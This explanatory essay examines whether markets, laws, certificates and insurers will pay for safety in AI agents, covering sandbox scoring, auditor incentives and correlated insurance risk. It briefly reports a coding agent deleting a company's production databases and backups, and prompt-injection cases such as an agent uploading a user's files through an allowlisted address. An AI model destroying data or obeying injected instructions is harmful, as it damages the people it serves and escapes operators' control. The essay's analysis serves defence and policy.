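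Most of these controls limit what an agent can reach, but the joint guidance also covers how it behaves. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* lists "behaviour risks" among its five categories and says the agencies want people to approve high-impact actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors ask for "ongoing visibility and assurance", which is much harder to buy than a default-deny network. They also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent, advice that vendors have little reason to offer.

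Laws could create firmer demand for checks, but so far they have mostly led to demand for documents. Seth and Sankarapu compared the evidence that AI rules assume is available with the access that independent verifiers can get. In each of their seven main cases, the two failed to match for at least one claim. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because it breaks broad principles into things people can test. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required third parties to assess the most powerful models and imposed civil penalties. Its successor, SB 53, kept the claims about catastrophic risk but dropped those means of verifying them.

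Two other California bills, as introduced in 2025, addressed the market for checks itself. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A legal defence makes a certificate valuable to a developer even if it is inaccurate, so such a scheme depends heavily on who supervises the certifiers.

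### How safety could pay

The optimistic view is that someone, perhaps a court, a customer or an insurer, will demand safety as soon as unsafe agents cost them money.

Courts can make operators pay for the harm their agents do to others. The British law firm Stewarts says in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that showing an agent has "gone rogue" probably isn't enough for a claim under an operator's errors-and-omissions cover. The claimant generally has to show that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the harm. An operator with a good sandbox, a test record and complete logs is therefore in a stronger position. But if the operator did take such steps, the victim may have to bear the loss or claim on its own insurance.

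Customers can ask for evidence before they buy. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, presents its AIUC-1 certificate as proof for its customers' security, legal and procurement departments. Zeltser thinks buyers' requests are the clearest reason for a vendor to get the certificate. A small company has little bargaining power, but it benefits if a bank has already asked the same vendor for the evidence.

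Insurers can charge less for a safer agent. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, argued this to Fortune (2025) by comparison with car insurance, and his company's business depends on it. Insurers can also inspect before agreeing to cover anyone. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that the specialist insurer Armilla first tests a model for vulnerabilities and declines some uses, including medical diagnostics. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* proposes that insurers ask questions such as whether a named person answers for each system and what stops an agent from going beyond its scope. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* suggests that insurers could become private regulators in this way.

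The outcome depends on whether the premium falls when the company adopts the safeguard. The accounts company could put emails that mention money into fixed templates. This would cost €2,000 a year in staff time and avoid €6,000 a year in concessions. Suppose a policy covers such concessions in full, and the insurer charges 1.5 times the loss it expects.

| Arrangement | Company saves by using templates | Less the cost of templates |
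|---|---|---|
| No insurance | €6,000 in losses | €4,000 better off |
| Premium responds to the templates | €9,000 in premium | €7,000 better off |
| Premium is the same either way | Nothing | €2,000 worse off |

In the last case, insurance removes the company's reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. A deductible restores some of that reason by making the company pay part of each loss. But the insurer can charge less for using templates only if it can check that the company uses them and has some idea how much they help.

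### What buyers can't see

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. His main example was used cars. Suppose half of all agent gateways are good and half are poor. A good one costs €8,000 to supply and is worth €10,000 to a buyer. A poor one costs €3,000 and is worth €4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, €7,000. The makers of good gateways can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market. Only poor gateways remain, and once buyers realise this, they pay no more than €4,000.

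Real markets seldom collapse so completely, and Akerlof discussed what prevents it, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Security has an extra difficulty, because using a product may reveal little about its quality. The owner of a bad car soon finds out by driving it, but a company with a bad sandbox may never find out if no agent tries to leave it.

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (March 2026) is an attempt to make sandbox quality visible. It scores a sandbox's strength on each of seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and audit.

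| Strength | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A convention that the program can ignore |
| 2 | Software that the program can't bypass from inside, though an operator can reconfigure it |
| 3 | The kernel, with no way to undo the limit once it applies |
| 4 | The resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox |

The accounts agent's scripts have no network connection, so they score 4 for the network layer. The harness reaches its four services through a proxy, so it scores 2. A buyer told only that both are "sandboxed" would miss this difference. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, praises the scheme for making such comparisons possible. The project has scored 26 products.

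Nearly all of those scores, however, come from the products' documentation, so for now a buyer is mostly comparing vendors' own claims. The project has a program that can test a real sandbox, and scores from those tests would be much more useful.

The scoring rules also have weaknesses that better data wouldn't fix. The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed if files, network and credentials each score at least 2. Claude Cowork would probably have met that standard when an attacker's instructions led it to upload a user's files through an address on its allowlist. The virtual machine, the proxy and the protected credentials all worked. The taxonomy also advises buyers to combine products and count the highest score in each layer. Applied carelessly to the accounts agent, this rule would give the whole system a 4 for network because the scripts have no network access, even though the harness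 sends emails.

Coder's chief executive points out two more omissions. No layer has a score for what happens after containment fails, such as how quickly someone can cut the agent off, and the audit layer has none for how fast an alert reaches a person. When the chief executive tried to score OpenAI's test environment after the attack on Hugging Face, most of the necessary facts weren't public. OpenAI's network boundary, which hadn't held, looked like a 2.

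### Who pays the auditor

Certificates are supposed to solve Akerlof's problem, but the vendor pays for them. Under AIUC-1, the vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when debt issuers paid the agencies that rated their debt, and inflated ratings were one result.

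AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on agents it certifies. This is a good answer to the extent that AIUC does bear them. In its announcement about ElevenLabs, AIUC says that "leading insurers" offer the cover. If other insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC mainly risks its reputation, and it collects its fees long before anyone knows how well the agents perform.

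The field is also small enough that roles overlap. Fieldguide holds an AIUC-1 certificate for its agents and sells a platform that auditors can use for AIUC-1 audits. In Fieldguide's announcement, an AIUC co-founder says auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Several thousand test scenarios and an annual audit can't support a claim that broad.

Companies pay for their own financial audits too, and investors still find those audits useful. But financial auditors can lose their licences or be sued, and they check accounts against rules that took decades to settle. Auditors of AI agents have no agreed way to measure whether an agent will behave well in untested situations.

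More money won't necessarily produce that measurement. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient" that favours quick tests of behaviour over deeper verification. Companies want to release products soon, governments want their national industries to compete, and quick tests are easier to do. Once a law accepts such tests as evidence, later laws will probably copy it. They offer this as a reason to expect the problem to persist, but don't claim to have proved the cause. The products on sale are consistent with their account. A vendor can get a certificate this year for passing today's tests, but has little to gain from paying for research that might show those tests to be inadequate.

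### What insurers can price

Insurers usually set prices using years of claims data. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, from August 2026, notes that insurers have relatively little claims history for losses caused by AI, and that the industry is still learning what autonomous models can do. Suppose an insurer covers 300 companies' agents for a year and receives no claims. By the rule of three, the annual chance of a claim could still be as high as 1%. If a typical loss is €200,000, the fair price per company is between almost nothing and €2,000 a year. Many of those companies will be using a different model the following year, so the first year's claims record may no longer reflect their risk.

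Insurers also have to decide which events to cover. Most cyber policies are written on the assumption that there is an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) uses the case to show the problem. There was no attacker, only an agent with valid credentials and too many permissions, so a cyber insurer might not have to pay. Harm that an agent causes within its permissions can therefore go uninsured, and a sandbox can fail to prevent it too.

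Some insurers are excluding AI risks, while others are starting to cover them explicitly. In January 2026, the body that drafts standard US policy wording introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, and some insurers have gone further with "absolute" exclusions in other lines. The National Law Review presents Cowbell's policy as a sign that explicit AI cover is maturing. Leading cyber insurers have also begun to offer such cover, but sometimes with a low limit, such as $500,000 within a $5 million policy.

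How an insurer groups losses can matter as much as the policy limit. Suppose one error leads an agent to make 50 wrong payments of €4,000 each, and the deductible is €10,000 per event. The company can claim €190,000 if the insurer treats the payments as one event, but nothing if it treats them as 50, because each payment is below the deductible. Stewarts expects disputes over how to group losses caused by agents, which can take thousands of actions in one incident.

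Shared models create a larger problem. Insurance works because the premiums of many customers pay for the losses of a few, and Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, stress that those losses must be largely independent. Take 10,000 insured companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $50,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totalling $5 million, and will very rarely see more than 130. Suppose instead that all 10,000 use the same model, and a fault in it hits them all once in a hundred years. The average cost is still $5 million a year, but the year of the fault costs $500 million. An executive at the insurance broker Aon has said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. Some insurers already exclude such events.

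An insurer can reduce this risk by limiting how many of its customers depend on one model, though that is difficult when a few developers supply most of the market. Governments can also intervene. Artzt and deVadoss write that no insurer in the 1950s would offer unlimited liability cover for a nuclear accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The law made nuclear power insurable by limiting what operators could owe rather than by making reactors safer.

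### Which gaps are likely to narrow

Markets should work best where buyers can check the result. An administrator can test whether a container reaches the internet, whether a credential expires and whether a log is complete. Official guidance already recommends these controls, vendors sell them, and tested sandbox scores would make them easier to compare. Policy wording should also become clearer as insurers and customers argue over real claims. The law firm Fenwick sees a parallel with cyber risk, which insurers first covered implicitly and later excluded or moved into separate policies.

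Prompt injection will probably become rarer without disappearing. In December 2025, the NCSC warned that programmers may never be able to eliminate it as they can SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form becomes a database command. Programmers can send a database its commands and data separately, but a language model has no firm boundary between the two. OpenAI wrote in the same month that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

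Later evidence is consistent with both statements. In one of Anthropic's tests, only 0.09% of attempted attacks on recent Claude models succeeded. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but it also prevented many tasks from being completed. In its August 2026 advice, the NCSC still told organisations to plan for agents that don't function as expected. Munich Re's head of AI insurance told Newsmax in March that no technical method can fully prevent a model from making errors. He has an interest in saying this because he sells cover for such errors, but developers who would prefer it to be false say much the same about prompt injection.

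The gap in content-level safety looks harder to close, because a rule on recipients and attachments can't detect whether an email reveals too much. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but a buyer will still need to check a sample of real emails to find out how many. Evidence about hidden objectives requires a scientific advance, and although demand may encourage the research, it can't guarantee when the advance will come.

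Forecasts of the AI insurance market's size are little evidence of whether it will close the gap, and they often come from firms that expect to profit from it. Munich Re's head of AI insurance thinks the market could outgrow cyber insurance. Deloitte, which advises insurers, projects up to $4.8 billion in AI insurance premiums worldwide by 2032. Munich Re puts the cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025, about three times Deloitte's upper figure, so the two forecasts are consistent only if Munich Re's executive has a much later date in mind.

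Cyber insurance is also a useful precedent, because many well-understood security weaknesses remain despite the size of that market. In November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, attributed the rise in cyber incidents to weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years and that attackers can now find and exploit at scale. Security might be even worse without insurers' questionnaires and premiums.
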